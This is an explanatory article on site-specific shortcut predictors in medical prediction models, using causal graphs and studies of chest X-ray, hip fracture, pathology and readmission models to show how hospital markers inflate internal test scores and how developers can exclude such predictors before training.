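# Using causal graphs to find and exclude site-specific shortcut predictors before training

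## What a site-tied shortcut is and how to read a causal graph

A prediction model is a rule that estimates an unknown fact about a case from known ones. Developers usually fit it to past records by computer. In medicine the case is a patient, and the unknown fact, or target, may be a disease the patient already has or a future event. The known facts, called predictors, may be columns in a table or properties of an image. A model can also learn to estimate the target from signs of where a record came from, which works at the hospitals that supplied the training records but tends to fail elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning.

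*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) gives the example of a model trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays from four hospitals. Its developers hope it will detect lung opacity, the clouding that a physician looks for. But some of the hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, and each X-ray carries its hospital's watermark in the top right corner. The model can score well by detecting the watermark and estimating a higher probability of COVID-19 for X-rays from the hospitals with more cases. This shortcut helps little at a fifth hospital with a different watermark or none.

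Bellamy and colleagues draw their case from an experiment in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rather than training a model themselves. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built networks like the published COVID-19 detectors, using positive films from one source and negative films from another. The two sources used different styles of laterality marker, the small label that shows which side of the body is which. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The models lost half of their predictive performance on films from other hospitals.

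A shortcut predictor is an input that carries information about the target at the training sites for a reason that does not hold everywhere the model will be used. "Site" can mean a hospital, a department, a scanner or a whole dataset. Whether an input is a shortcut depends on where the model will be used, as Bellamy and colleagues stress. If only the four hospitals used the model, and their watermarks and mix of patients never changed, the watermark would be a good predictor.

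Many authors use "shortcut" more loosely. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) applies it to anything that predicts the target in the training data without being causally related to the task, and lists "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" among the other names for it. This wider sense includes the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and that a network may detect instead of the collapse. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) points out that a model that relies on such common medical practice may generalise well and still have little clinical use. It would miss patients who have not yet been treated. That is a real fault, but the shortcut is not site-tied if every hospital drains collapsed lungs in the same way.

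### Internal tests, external tests and two measures

An internal test uses new records from the training sites, and an external test uses records from other sites, though *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* also counts later patients at the same hospital as external. Either test can measure two separate things.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC below 0.5 means that the model tends to give higher scores to patients without the disease.

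Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model assigns 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the disease. Halving all of a well-calibrated model's predicted risks would make them wrong by a factor of two, but AUC would stay the same because the ranking would not change. This is why *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting AUC together with a calibration plot, which shows predicted risk against observed frequency.

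A shortcut can harm both a model's ranking of patients and the calibration of its risks. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays in which three quarters of the diseased patients had a chest drain and three quarters of the others had none. Its AUC was 0.995 on test X-rays where drains and disease went together, but 0.226, far worse than guessing, where the association was reversed. Another of their models, tested on a balanced set, gave risks that were too high for patients with a drain and too low for patients without. Kina and Petersen attribute this to the model having fitted its risks to the share of diseased patients in each group of the training data, since those shares were different in the test set. A hospital's watermark can cause the same problems, with patients grouped by hospital instead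 of by drain.

### Overfitting, chance and unused traces

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* defines overfitting as the tendency of models to capture some of the random variation in a dataset. An overfitted model has in effect memorised quirks of individual records. An internal test exposes this because new records lack those quirks, even when they come from the same hospital. The test does not expose a shortcut, because the new records carry the same watermarks and come from the same mix of patients.

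Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with a toy network that had to tell stars from moons. In the training images the stars always stood at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. Once the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it fell to guessing: it had learned position. They sort decision rules by the first test that each one fails, which carries over to sites like this:

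| What the rule rests on | Training records | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative property | fails | fails | fails |
| Quirks of individual records | passes | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails |
| Intended property | passes | passes | passes |

The usual remedies for overfitting therefore do nothing about shortcuts. Zech and colleagues followed standard practice and stopped training when performance on held-out films stopped improving, but those films came from the training hospitals, and some of the models still did worse at outside hospitals.

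Chance correlations, which are common in small samples, are easier to get rid of because they fade as records accumulate. The typical correlation between two unrelated quantities is about 0.1 in 100 records and 0.01 in 10,000. Bellamy and colleagues give the example of the number of ribs, which has no link to COVID-19 and which a model will discard given enough training data. But adding more films from the same four hospitals only makes the watermark's association firmer. Size alone doesn't make very large datasets safe, and Geirhos and colleagues note that they usually contain many shortcut opportunities.

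A trace of the site can also be present in the data without doing harm. If all four hospitals had the same share of infected patients, their watermarks would carry no information about infection. Even an informative trace matters only if the model uses it. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared how well patient traits could be recovered with how much classifiers relied on them, using 230,697 X-rays from one medical centre. They passed the X-rays through pretrained networks, each of which turns an image into a list of numbers. A simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from those numbers with an AUC of 0.942. The researchers then subtracted the part of the numbers that varied linearly with sex and retrained the classifiers for ten findings such as pneumonia. Average AUC fell by less than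 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, with an AUC of 0.774, yet removing it lowered the average by 0.018. The size of the drop was best explained by how strongly a trait was associated with the finding.

The result concerns patient traits and only their linear use; a more flexible network could still recover sex from the stripped numbers. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly cautions that being able to decode the hospital or scanner from a model's internal numbers does not show that the model relies on it. Stronger evidence comes from altering the suspected cue while leaving the clinical content unchanged, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their markers. A developer who wants to exclude predictors before training has no model to test this way, but can use a causal graph to check whether the site trace has any route to the target.

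### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph, which statisticians call a directed acyclic graph (DAG), shows variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. An arrow from X to Y means that intervening on X would change the distribution of Y, while intervening on Y would not change X. *A causal framework for the drivers of animal social network structure* explains that the graph is purely qualitative, showing which effects exist but not their size or form. Leaving out an arrow means claiming that there is no direct effect.

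A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Statistical association flows along a path when it is open, which depends on the path's shape and on which variables the analyst conditions on. Conditioning on a variable means holding it fixed, for instance by looking only at one hospital's records. Giving a variable to a model as a predictor also conditions on it, because the model then estimates the target for patients with that value.

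There are three shapes to know, and the watermark can serve for all of them.

In a chain, one variable affects another through a third, such as infection → hospital → watermark. Infection influences which hospital admits the patient, and the hospital determines the watermark. The path is open, so the watermark carries information about infection. Conditioning on the hospital closes the path, because films from a single hospital all have the same watermark, which then gives no information about infection.

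With a common cause, the arrows point outward from the middle variable, as in infection ← district → hospital. Suppose an outbreak strikes one district, whose residents all go to the nearest hospital. Infection and hospital are then correlated because both depend on where the patient lives, even though infection doesn't influence the choice of hospital. This path is also open, and comparing only residents of the same district closes it.

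A common effect, or collider, is the reverse, with two arrowheads meeting in the middle: infection → inclusion in the dataset ← hospital. This path starts closed, and conditioning on the collider opens it. People find this hard to believe, so a numerical example follows.

Suppose hospitals A and B each take chest films of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are infected. Knowing a patient's hospital then gives no information about whether the patient is infected. A research team builds a dataset from these films. It keeps all the films of infected patients from both hospitals and all the films of uninfected patients from A, but it has storage for only one in nine of the films of uninfected patients from B.

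| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Infected films taken | 100 | 100 |
| Uninfected films taken | 900 | 900 |
| Infected films in the dataset | 100 | 100 |
| Uninfected films in the dataset | 900 | 100 |
| Infected share, all films | 10% | 10% |
| Infected share, dataset | 10% | 50% |

In the dataset, a film from B is five times as likely to show an infected patient. Neither hospital has changed; the team created this association solely by conditioning on inclusion. A model trained on these films would predict more accurately if it treated B's watermark as a sign of disease, both in training and on an internal test drawn from the same dataset. In daily use at hospital B, where one patient in ten is infected, it would badly overestimate the risk. The COVID-19 datasets that DeGrave and colleagues criticised were close to the extreme case, in which source and disease coincide, because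 one source supplied only positive films and the other only negative ones.

Bellamy and colleagues give the general rule. A path is open when the analyst has conditioned on none of its non-colliders and, for every collider on it, has conditioned on either the collider or a later effect of it. One closed point closes the whole path, but two variables may have several paths between them, and a single open one is enough for an association. Adding a predictor to a model can open a path as well as close one, so including every predictor and letting the computer decide is not a neutral policy.

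A shortcut predictor has at least one open path to the target that does not hold across the training and deployment settings. Infection clouds the lungs at the fifth hospital as it does at the first four, so the path from infection to lung opacity still holds there, but the path through the hospital to the watermark does not. Bellamy and colleagues use this difference to sort predictors into three classes, which guide the choice of what to exclude.

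### Why prediction seemed to need no causes

Epidemiologists have long drawn such graphs for another purpose, to estimate causal effects. To find out whether a drug prevents strokes, they must decide which other differences between patients to adjust for, and that decision requires causal knowledge. Prediction seemed not to require such knowledge, since a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. The same reasoning encouraged what Bellamy and colleagues describe as the canonical approach of deep learning, which is to supply as many inputs as possible and learn from the data alone which combinations predict best.

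The reasoning is sound as long as future records come from the same source as the training records. Any association that holds in a large enough sample will then hold again, whatever its cause, and an internal test is fair. Deploying the model elsewhere breaks this condition, and failures at new hospitals drew attention to the problem. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) reports that recent interest in the mismatch between training and test data has produced many methods for finding predictive relations that stay the same across settings, but that their frameworks differ so much that the methods are hard to compare. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers rarely use the causal methods. The review screened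 1,761 articles on clinical prediction models for tabular data and found 18 that met its criteria. Its search stopped in August 2023, so the count will be higher by now.

How much causal knowledge a developer needs is debatable. Bellamy and colleagues argue that nothing else can separate a shortcut from a sound predictor, since both improve the fit. That seems right when records are pooled from a fixed set of hospitals without site labels. With site labels, a developer can see which associations vary between the training sites, and some methods use this variation. But an association that holds across four training hospitals may still fail at a fifth. Nobody can rule this out from the training records alone, so someone has to judge how the fifth hospital works.

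### The order of the work

The developer first names the sites where the model will be used, since a predictor counts as a shortcut only relative to them. People who know how the records are produced then draw the causal graph and mark what differs between sites. A causal graph with extra nodes for these differences is called a selection diagram. They use the graph to decide which predictors have an open path that will not hold at those sites, and exclude those predictors before training. A watermark can be excluded by cropping the image. It is much harder to exclude the faint signature that a scanner leaves across a whole film, which is invisible and which experts may not think of.

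Training then proceeds as usual on what is left, followed by internal and external tests. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken on outside films as well as on their own, so part of a good external score may come from cues that happened to carry over to that test site but may not carry over to the next.

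## How a hospital's marker comes to predict disease

The watermark shortcut can arise only when the disease is more common in one hospital's records than in another's and the records identify which hospital they came from. Neither condition is unusual, since hospitals treat different patients and own different machines.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to test whether neural networks that read X-rays maintain their performance at outside hospitals. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network run by Indiana University.

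The share of films labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana films were of outpatients. Software labelled the films from radiologists' reports at both Mount Sinai and NIH, but the Mount Sinai software counted a film as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Part of the gap may therefore come from labelling rather than disease, and a model can exploit differences in labelling as well as differences in patients.

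The researchers trained one network on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both. The third had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from NIH and Mount Sinai, and 0.815 on the Indiana films.

They also trained a network to identify the hospital system from the film alone. It was right for more than 99.9% of NIH films (22,050 of 22,062) and Mount Sinai films (8,386 of 8,388), and for 95.6% of Indiana films (737 of 771). One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, though. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 squares, an average of 36 per film were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. (The squares are not fully independent, because the network's output for one square also depends on the pixels around it.) Zech and colleagues suspect the cause is subtle differences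 in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

Another network correctly identified whether each of Mount Sinai's 6,254 portable test films came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive held the Fujifilm films in inverted colours, with air showing as white, and they carried distinctive text. Although these differences were obvious, the team of doctors and engineers had not anticipated them and found them only by looking through the films afterwards.

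### What the site alone is worth

How much can a model gain from knowing only the hospital? Suppose a score gives every Mount Sinai film the same high value and every NIH film the same low one. Draw one film with pneumonia and one without, at random. Let p be the share of pneumonia films that come from Mount Sinai, and q the share of the other films that come from NIH. The score ranks the pair correctly if the pneumonia film is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, which has probability pq. If both films come from the same hospital the score is tied, and AUC counts a tie as half. So

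AUC = pq + ½[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] = ½(p + q).

The joint test set had 8,388 Mount Sinai films and 22,062 NIH films. At the prevalences above, about 2,869 of the Mount Sinai films and 265 of the NIH films show pneumonia, so p is 0.916. That leaves 5,519 films without pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 21,797 at NIH, so q is 0.798. Half the sum of p and q is 0.857. Zech and colleagues ran this check after outside review of their analysis and got 0.861. The difference arises mostly because pneumonia was slightly more common in the Mount Sinai test films than in the full dataset. The accuracy figures in the paper suggest a prevalence of about 35.8% in those test films, which gives 0.860 in the formula.

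A score that ignores the image can therefore achieve most of the joint network's AUC of 0.931. Ranking films within each hospital can account for the rest. Tested on one hospital at a time, the network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai films and 0.733 on NIH films. Suppose a model ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film and ranked films within each hospital exactly that well. The hospital alone would give the right order in about 74% of pairs. In another 18%, both films are from Mount Sinai, and the model would get 80.5% of those right. In 6.5%, both are from NIH, and it would get 73.3% of those right. It would get the remaining pairs wrong, for an overall AUC of 0.93. This doesn't prove that the network worked that way, but it shows that doing so would be enough to reach its score.

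The pooled figure was misleading even for the hospitals that had supplied the training films, because a doctor at Mount Sinai never has to compare a Mount Sinai patient with an NIH patient. Within each hospital, the joint network ranked patients about as well as the networks trained on one hospital did, scoring 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH. Zech and colleagues also set the alarm threshold on each test set so that the network caught 95% of pneumonia films. At that threshold, it raised a false alarm on 29% of the films without pneumonia in the pooled test, but on 55% of them at Mount Sinai alone and 77% at NIH alone. The false alarm rate in Indiana was also 77%.

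The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 mostly shows how much the pooled test overstated the joint network's performance, not how much the shortcut harmed it in Indiana. The joint network did better there than the networks trained only at NIH (0.725) or only at Mount Sinai (0.756). These figures are rough because the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia films, but they suggest that pooling did no net harm.

Differences in prevalence between training hospitals do not explain every drop in external performance. The network trained only at NIH fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the one trained only at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH. Each network was trained on data from one hospital, so it could not have learned a difference in prevalence between hospitals.

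The formula also shows when a marker barely predicts disease. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the 28,841 portable films from the Mount Sinai wards and 32.8% of the 2,235 from the emergency department. Department alone gives an AUC of about 0.51, barely better than guessing, even though a network can read the department without error. In COVID-19 datasets where the source matches the disease label exactly, p and q are both 1, and the source alone gives a perfect score. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) reports that training on data of this kind gave an AUC of 1.00 on the sources used in training and 0.38 on others.

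### Changing only the prevalence

Mount Sinai and NIH differ in many ways besides their pneumonia rates. To isolate the effect of those rates, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts. Every cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of the cases between the hospitals changed. They trained a network on each cohort and tested it on new films with the same split and on the Indiana films. The results below come from the study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The column for site alone is calculated from the formula.

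| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from site alone | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In the balanced cohort, the hospital carries no information about pneumonia, and the network performed equally well on internal and external data. In the top row, 990 of the 1,000 cases come from Mount Sinai (p = 0.99) and 9,990 of the 19,000 non-cases come from NIH (q = 0.526). Site alone gives 0.76, which is higher than the balanced-cohort network achieved from the appearance of the lungs.

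Site alone predicts disease just as well in the bottom row, but the internal AUC is 0.849 rather than 0.899. The likely reason is that nearly all the cases in the bottom row are NIH films, so the remaining pairs come mostly from NIH, and the earlier networks had ranked NIH films less well than Mount Sinai ones. A model that sorted entirely by hospital would need an AUC of about 0.80 among Mount Sinai films to reach 0.899, and about 0.69 among NIH films to reach 0.849. The earlier networks' AUCs were close to both of these values.

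The experiment is strong evidence that unequal prevalence inflates internal test scores, because nothing else about the sampling was meant to change. The evidence that it harms performance elsewhere is weaker. All four unbalanced networks did worse in Indiana than the balanced one, but the Indiana set had only 39 cases, and the 95% confidence intervals for the best and worst scores there overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). The paper's significance tests compare each network's internal score with its own Indiana score, not the Indiana scores with one another.

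### Hip fractures and the choice of scanner

This kind of shortcut can arise within a single hospital system. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals and clinics, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Doctors send patients to different departments according to how urgent the case looks, and the departments have different scanners. The scanner used therefore partly reflects what the doctors suspected.

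The researchers used the image alone to predict the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, the manufacturer with 0.98 and the fracture with 0.78. They then predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 using only records of how the hospital had handled the patient, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order. Adding the image to those records did not improve the prediction.

To find out what the image model relied on, they built new test sets around the same 207 fracture films. Each set paired every fracture film with a film without a fracture, and the pairs became more and more alike:

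| How the films without a fracture were chosen | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other hospital records | 0.52 |

The model performed at about chance on the last kind of pair. A recent fall is a sound reason to expect a fracture at any hospital, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 does not necessarily indicate a site-specific shortcut. The further drop to 0.52 relates to hospital routine, which may differ at another hospital.

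The model was weak, however, and its design made it likely to rely on differences between scanners. The researchers used a network pretrained on everyday photographs, shrank the films to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised each film in ten numbers that captured the main variation between films. Scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers, so the classifier had little other information to use.

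Badgeley and colleagues also ran the matching test on a stronger fracture detector, which other researchers had built in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on both random and fully matched pairs. It was trained on about twice as many films, all from emergency departments, and 12% of them showed fractures. One network cropped each film to the hip joint, and a second examined the joint at high resolution. There were fewer hospital records to match on, so the test was less strict, but the result still shows that a network need not rely on the shortcut when the fracture itself is easy to learn.

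### Tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of stained tissue. The Cancer Genome Atlas is a public archive of such slides from many hospitals, and researchers have trained networks on it to predict survival, gene mutations and other features. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) looked for both conditions in slides from more than 3,000 patients across six types of cancer.

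They found that tumour stage varied between hospitals in all six cancers. In breast cancer, so did age, ancestry, several tumour markers and the share of patients whose disease progressed within three years. They also found that a network could identify which hospital had sent a slide, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Patients' clinical characteristics alone gave an average of only 0.623, so most of what identifies a hospital probably comes from how it prepares and scans slides. Laboratories freeze tissue or fix it in formalin, stain it for different lengths of time with different formulas, and use different scanners and image compression. Standard methods for evening out the colours reduced the network's AUC, but it stayed above 0.85 on average.

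Howard and colleagues then measured how this affects reported accuracy. Developers commonly split the slides into three parts at random, train on two, test on the third and rotate, so slides from the same hospital end up in both the training and test sets. The researchers compared this with a split that keeps all of a hospital's slides in one part. Of 56 features that networks could predict under the usual split, 51 had a lower AUC when hospitals were kept apart, and 20 were no longer detectable. For ancestry in breast cancer patients, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507.

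For most features, performance did not collapse like this. The average loss across all 58 features they tested was 0.069, and the prediction of tumour grade in head and neck cancer did not get worse. Pathologists judge grade by looking at the tissue, so the slide certainly contains the information needed. Features with no obvious visible basis were generally more fragile, which fits the Australian hip result that models rely on the site most when the intended signal is faint. But performance can also collapse when the signal is real. As Howard and colleagues acknowledge, keeping hospitals apart can hide a true biological association that is present at only one of them, and some of the mutations were rare enough for chance to affect the scores.

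### A signature can do harm without predicting disease

Differences between machines can also harm a model when they don't predict the target. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, trained a COVID-19 detector on 300 films from one Spanish hospital, all taken with the same model of Fujifilm machine. Exactly half the films in every training and test set showed COVID-19, so neither hospital nor machine could predict infection.

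The detector's AUC still fell by 0.098 on films from the same machine model at a second hospital. It fell another 0.091 on films from a Carestream machine there, which processes images differently. It fell a further 0.146 on films from a General Electric machine, where the detector did no better than chance. The researchers attribute the last drop to that machine's linear response to radiation (the other two respond logarithmically), although its image processing also differed. Each test set had only 94 films.

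Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, found the same kind of failure with much newer networks. They trained classifiers on the outputs of 15 pretrained networks to sort white blood cells into five types, using images from a single source. On new images from that source, the classifiers scored 0.98 or more out of 1. On three datasets from other laboratories and scanners, the scores were 34% to 72% lower, and the average gap between the classifiers' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.004 to 0.35.

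Excluding a site marker would not have repaired either model. The cells and lungs looked different from those in training, which calls for more varied training images or a correction for the imaging machine. A developer who sees performance drop on external data should therefore not assume that a shortcut caused it.

### Whether current models still carry the site

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a network already pretrained on a very large collection of images, and train only a small classifier on its output. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that large-scale pretraining has not taught these networks to ignore the scanner, so the second condition still holds and the shortcut remains possible.

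Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested 18 public models, including the recent MedGemma, on chest X-rays in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026). A simple classifier using the models' output identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, for 85.7% of films. Always choosing the most common manufacturer would have been right for 31.9%. The classifier identified the institution, out of 37, for 46.6% of films, against 20.3% for always choosing the most common one. This is far below the near-perfect recognition in the pneumonia study, but choosing among 37 institutions is harder than choosing among three, and the classifier could use only the models' fixed output. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports near-perfect separation of four large public X-ray collections when a network trains directly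 on the images.

In pathology, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) measures this with a robustness index. For the 50 slide images that a model treats as most similar to a given one, the index compares how often they share its cancer type with how often they share its hospital. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, meaning that cancer type counted for more. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), that study covered ten models, and for all but one, a classifier could identify the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a later comparison of 20 models, none of which was fully robust, though those with more training data tended to be more robust.

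*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) tested whether pretraining creates the site signature or only preserves it, using brain scans of 546 people from six sites. The final output of a network pretrained on some 41,000 brain scans predicted the site with a score of about 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An untrained copy with random settings scored 0.96, and the raw scan, shrunk to a cube 12 points wide and used without any network, scored 0.95. The same cube scored only 0.33 for predicting the person's sex. Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the networks' output hardly changed the result for site, so recorded differences between the people do not explain it, although unrecorded ones such as head movement might contribute.

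At least in these brain images, then, the scan contains information about the site before any training. Training may still make that information easier to detect. *Biased data, biased AI* compares two networks of the same design on 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions in The Cancer Genome Atlas. One network was trained on everyday photographs, and its output predicted the institution with 70% accuracy. The other was trained to recognise cancer types in that archive, and its output predicted the institution with more than 86% accuracy, possibly because hospitals contributed different mixes of cancers and learning the site therefore helped the network recognise the cancer type.

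None of these measurements shows that a given diagnostic model uses the site. The usual evidence that a model does not is a good result on an external test, and this is often missing. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* could confirm independent external validation for only 173 of 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images.

With images, a developer should assume that the second condition holds and concentrate on checking the first, which takes only a count of cases and non-cases at each site. For two sites, the formula uses these counts to calculate the AUC of predicting disease from site alone. With more sites, the developer orders them by prevalence and counts correctly ranked and tied pairs in the same way. A result well above 0.5 means that a model could improve its predictions by recognising the site. The counts cannot show whether the gap in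 prevalence comes from the patients, the referrals or the labelling, or whether it will persist where the model will be used.

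## Naming the deployment sites and drawing the graph

Whether a predictor is a shortcut depends on where people will use the model, so the developer lists those sites before drawing the graph. In the COVID-19 example, adding a fifth hospital to the list makes the watermark a shortcut, even though the training data has not changed.

The list of sites needs dates as well as places. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, define a site as a location in both time and space, so a hospital that replaces its scanners in effect becomes a new site. They describe how developers who build models from hospital records often see a model do worse at a second hospital, recover once they add that hospital's data, and then perform almost at random at a third.

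The kind of site matters too. Ploddi and colleagues give the example of a model built on patients in Manchester hospitals. Moving it to other British hospitals is a smaller change than moving it to general practices, where records are produced differently.

The developer should also note whether each site will use the model unchanged or refit it to local records. *Prediction across healthcare settings* (Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2021) tested models that predicted which patients three American emergency departments would admit to hospital. Models trained on a department's own visits had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93, while models moved unchanged from another department had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.85. Keeping the predictors chosen at one hospital but refitting the model locally gave AUCs of 0.87 to 0.92. Excluding predictors that reflect local habits is meant for models that will be used unchanged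 at new sites. There is little reason to do it where every site will refit the model, because those predictors are then legitimate.

Some developers cannot name their deployment sites, for instance because they hope to sell the model to any hospital that wants it. They have to describe the kind of hospital instead, and allow for anything that could differ between two hospitals that fit the description.

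### What to find out about each site

The developer next asks people at each site how a patient becomes a row in a table or a film in an archive. Six things are worth writing down:

- Which patients go there. At Boston Children's Hospital, a national referral centre, Barak-Corren and colleagues found that the admission rate rose from 11% for patients who travelled less than 10 miles to about 50% for those who travelled 100. At a community hospital in the same state, distance made no such difference.
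- How staff or software label the target. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* reports on a model that predicts stays of more than four days. One database counted from the end of the operation, while the other hospital's documentation did not give the starting point or the rounding rule.
- Which machines the site owns, and which patients get which machine.
- What doctors order and prescribe, and for whom. At one hospital in Barak-Corren and colleagues' work, an order for a calcium test strongly predicted admission because doctors there ordered it as part of a routine set for the sickest patients. At another, staff measured height almost exclusively in patients who needed chemotherapy or had a severe eating disorder, so having a recorded height predicted admission.
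- How the site codes its records. Lasko and colleagues point out that two hospitals using the same international coding system for laboratory tests may still give equivalent tests different codes.
- What happens to the files afterwards, such as compression, colour inversion or averaging. In the lung study, both hospitals measured blood pressure inside an artery but summarised the readings differently.

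Lasko and colleagues explain why such differences occur throughout hospital records. Staff rarely record a disease process directly. They decide which tests to do, when to do them and how to write down the results, and these decisions all depend on the site. Doctors order many tests because they suspect an abnormal result, so the fact that a test was done is itself informative. A powerful model can learn what it implies when a test is done at a weekend or ordered by a particular doctor. Lasko and colleagues do not call this cheating, because a radiologist also wants to know who ordered a film and why.

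### What to tabulate

Interviews miss some differences between sites. The Mount Sinai team worked with doctors and still did not anticipate the inverted films. The developer should therefore also compare the training sites in a table with one column per site. The table should show the share of records with the target, the distribution of each predictor (including how often it is missing), and the direction and size of each predictor's association with the target.

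Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025) provide a useful example of such a table in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*. They tried to predict whether psychiatric patients at four Boston hospitals would be readmitted within 30 days, using age, sex, race, four diagnoses and length of stay. The hospitals belong to the same health system and share a records database. An odds ratio below 1 in the table means the odds of readmission fall as the predictor rises.

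| | Massachusetts General | McLean | Brigham and Women's | Faulkner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 18,772 | 29,845 | 1,406 | 1,053 |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 43.3% | 28.3% | 32.9% | 21.1% |
| Median length of stay | 6 days | 8 days | 5 days | 8 days |
| Odds ratio per extra day | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.013 | 1.010 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.978–0.984 | 1.000–1.001 | 1.005–1.023 | 1.001–1.019 |
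| Odds ratio for an anxiety diagnosis | 0.63 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 1.31 |

Ten extra days in hospital go with about 17% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General and about 14% higher odds at Brigham and Women's. The confidence intervals are far apart, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An anxiety diagnosis also points in opposite directions at Massachusetts General and McLean. (Its odds ratios at the two smaller hospitals are too uncertain to interpret.)

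Ren and colleagues suggest that the relation at Massachusetts General may be U-shaped, with most patients on the falling side. In their account, some patients with mild symptoms leave early and relapse, while sicker patients benefit from staying longer. But a single curve shared by all four hospitals would not explain the table, because stays at Brigham and Women's are about as short and the association there is positive. The labelling rule may also affect the relation. It counted any inpatient stay in the health system that began within 30 days of a discharge as a readmission, and merged only stays with overlapping dates, so a short stay at Massachusetts General followed by a transfer to McLean might count as a readmission. Ward staff could probably say how often that happens.

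The models' average F1 score, which combines the share of readmissions a model predicts with the share of its predicted readmissions that occur, fell from 0.661 at the training hospital to 0.616 at the others. Ren and colleagues tried giving more weight to training patients who resembled those at the new hospital, but it barely helped. This weighting corrects for a different mix of patients, but not for similar patients having different outcomes.

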